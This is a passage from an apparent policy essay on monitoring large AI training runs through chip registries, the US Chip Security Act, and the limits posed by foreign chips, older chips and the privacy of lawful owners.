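
If three independent measures each had an even chance of catching a run, all three would miss it only one time in eight. The measures can also strengthen one another, because the memory limit forces some evaders to use more sites, which need more staff and more purchases. But they are not fully independent, because a government that makes its own chips, pays for them from a secret budget and punishes informants weakens the registry, the financial inquiries and the whistleblower programme all at once. Rahman accepts that no single tool would defeat a determined government and expects the combination to make it possible to monitor one again, though nobody has tested this.

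### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act is the closest US measure to a registry. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026, by 42 votes to 0 according to *UNANIMOUS*, from Bill Huizenga's office. Prosecutors had just charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

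The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require tracking of advanced AI chips sent abroad. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company statements and location signals from the chips as possible methods. According to Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), the committee's text gives Commerce up to a year after the bill becomes law. Rehman, who has no legal background, argues that audits should be random or at very short notice, because an owner might see the "periodic" audits in the text coming. The criticism is sound, though the wording would also let Commerce choose irregular dates.

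By early December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, cites unnamed sources who say that congressional leaders and the last committee chairman whose consent they needed had agreed to keep it in the final version. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century. Eastland's list of three chip bills does not include the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act.

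The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately that the company could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Nvidia later decided to require tracking software from some overseas cloud providers, which makes Foster's account more believable.

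The act would supply only part of the registry needed to establish run totals. It would cover only chips that leave the United States, so three American companies training one model at home would not appear in it. For chips abroad, it would record their location but not what they were training.

### Foreign chips, old chips and lawful owners

A national registry can't list chips that a rival country makes for itself. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion piece by a former congressman, states without a source that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. It argues that tighter American rules would push more customers towards such suppliers, as satellite export rules did after 1998. If that happened, the registry would cover a smaller share of the world's chips. American whistleblower programmes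 have a similar limit. A Chinese engineer could apply for an award, but it would be a share of a fine that the United States would first have to collect.

Old chips leave a more temporary gap. A registry can include them, unlike a new kind of meter, but it has to rely on manufacturers' sales records and current owners' declarations. Because training methods can now mix different chips, a developer could add unregistered older chips to a registered cluster, and the registry would understate the run. MIRI's plan to locate existing chips at the outset would reduce the gap, but it needs cooperation from the governments where the chips are.

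Rahman rates a registry's burden on lawful owners as low, but that rating concerns cost and inconvenience more than privacy. A complete list of owners and addresses would be valuable to thieves and foreign spies, and a government could use it to pressure a university or company it disliked. Searching for licensees that share staff and investors would intrude further on privacy, because the issuer would need payroll and financial records from companies that have done nothing wrong.

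The issuer could limit that search to large licensees. If it examined only those with at least 1,000 chips, a developer would have to split a 30,000-chip run among more than 30 licensees to avoid scrutiny. Universities and hospitals with a few dozen chips would appear in the registry, but the issuer would not need to see their payrolls.
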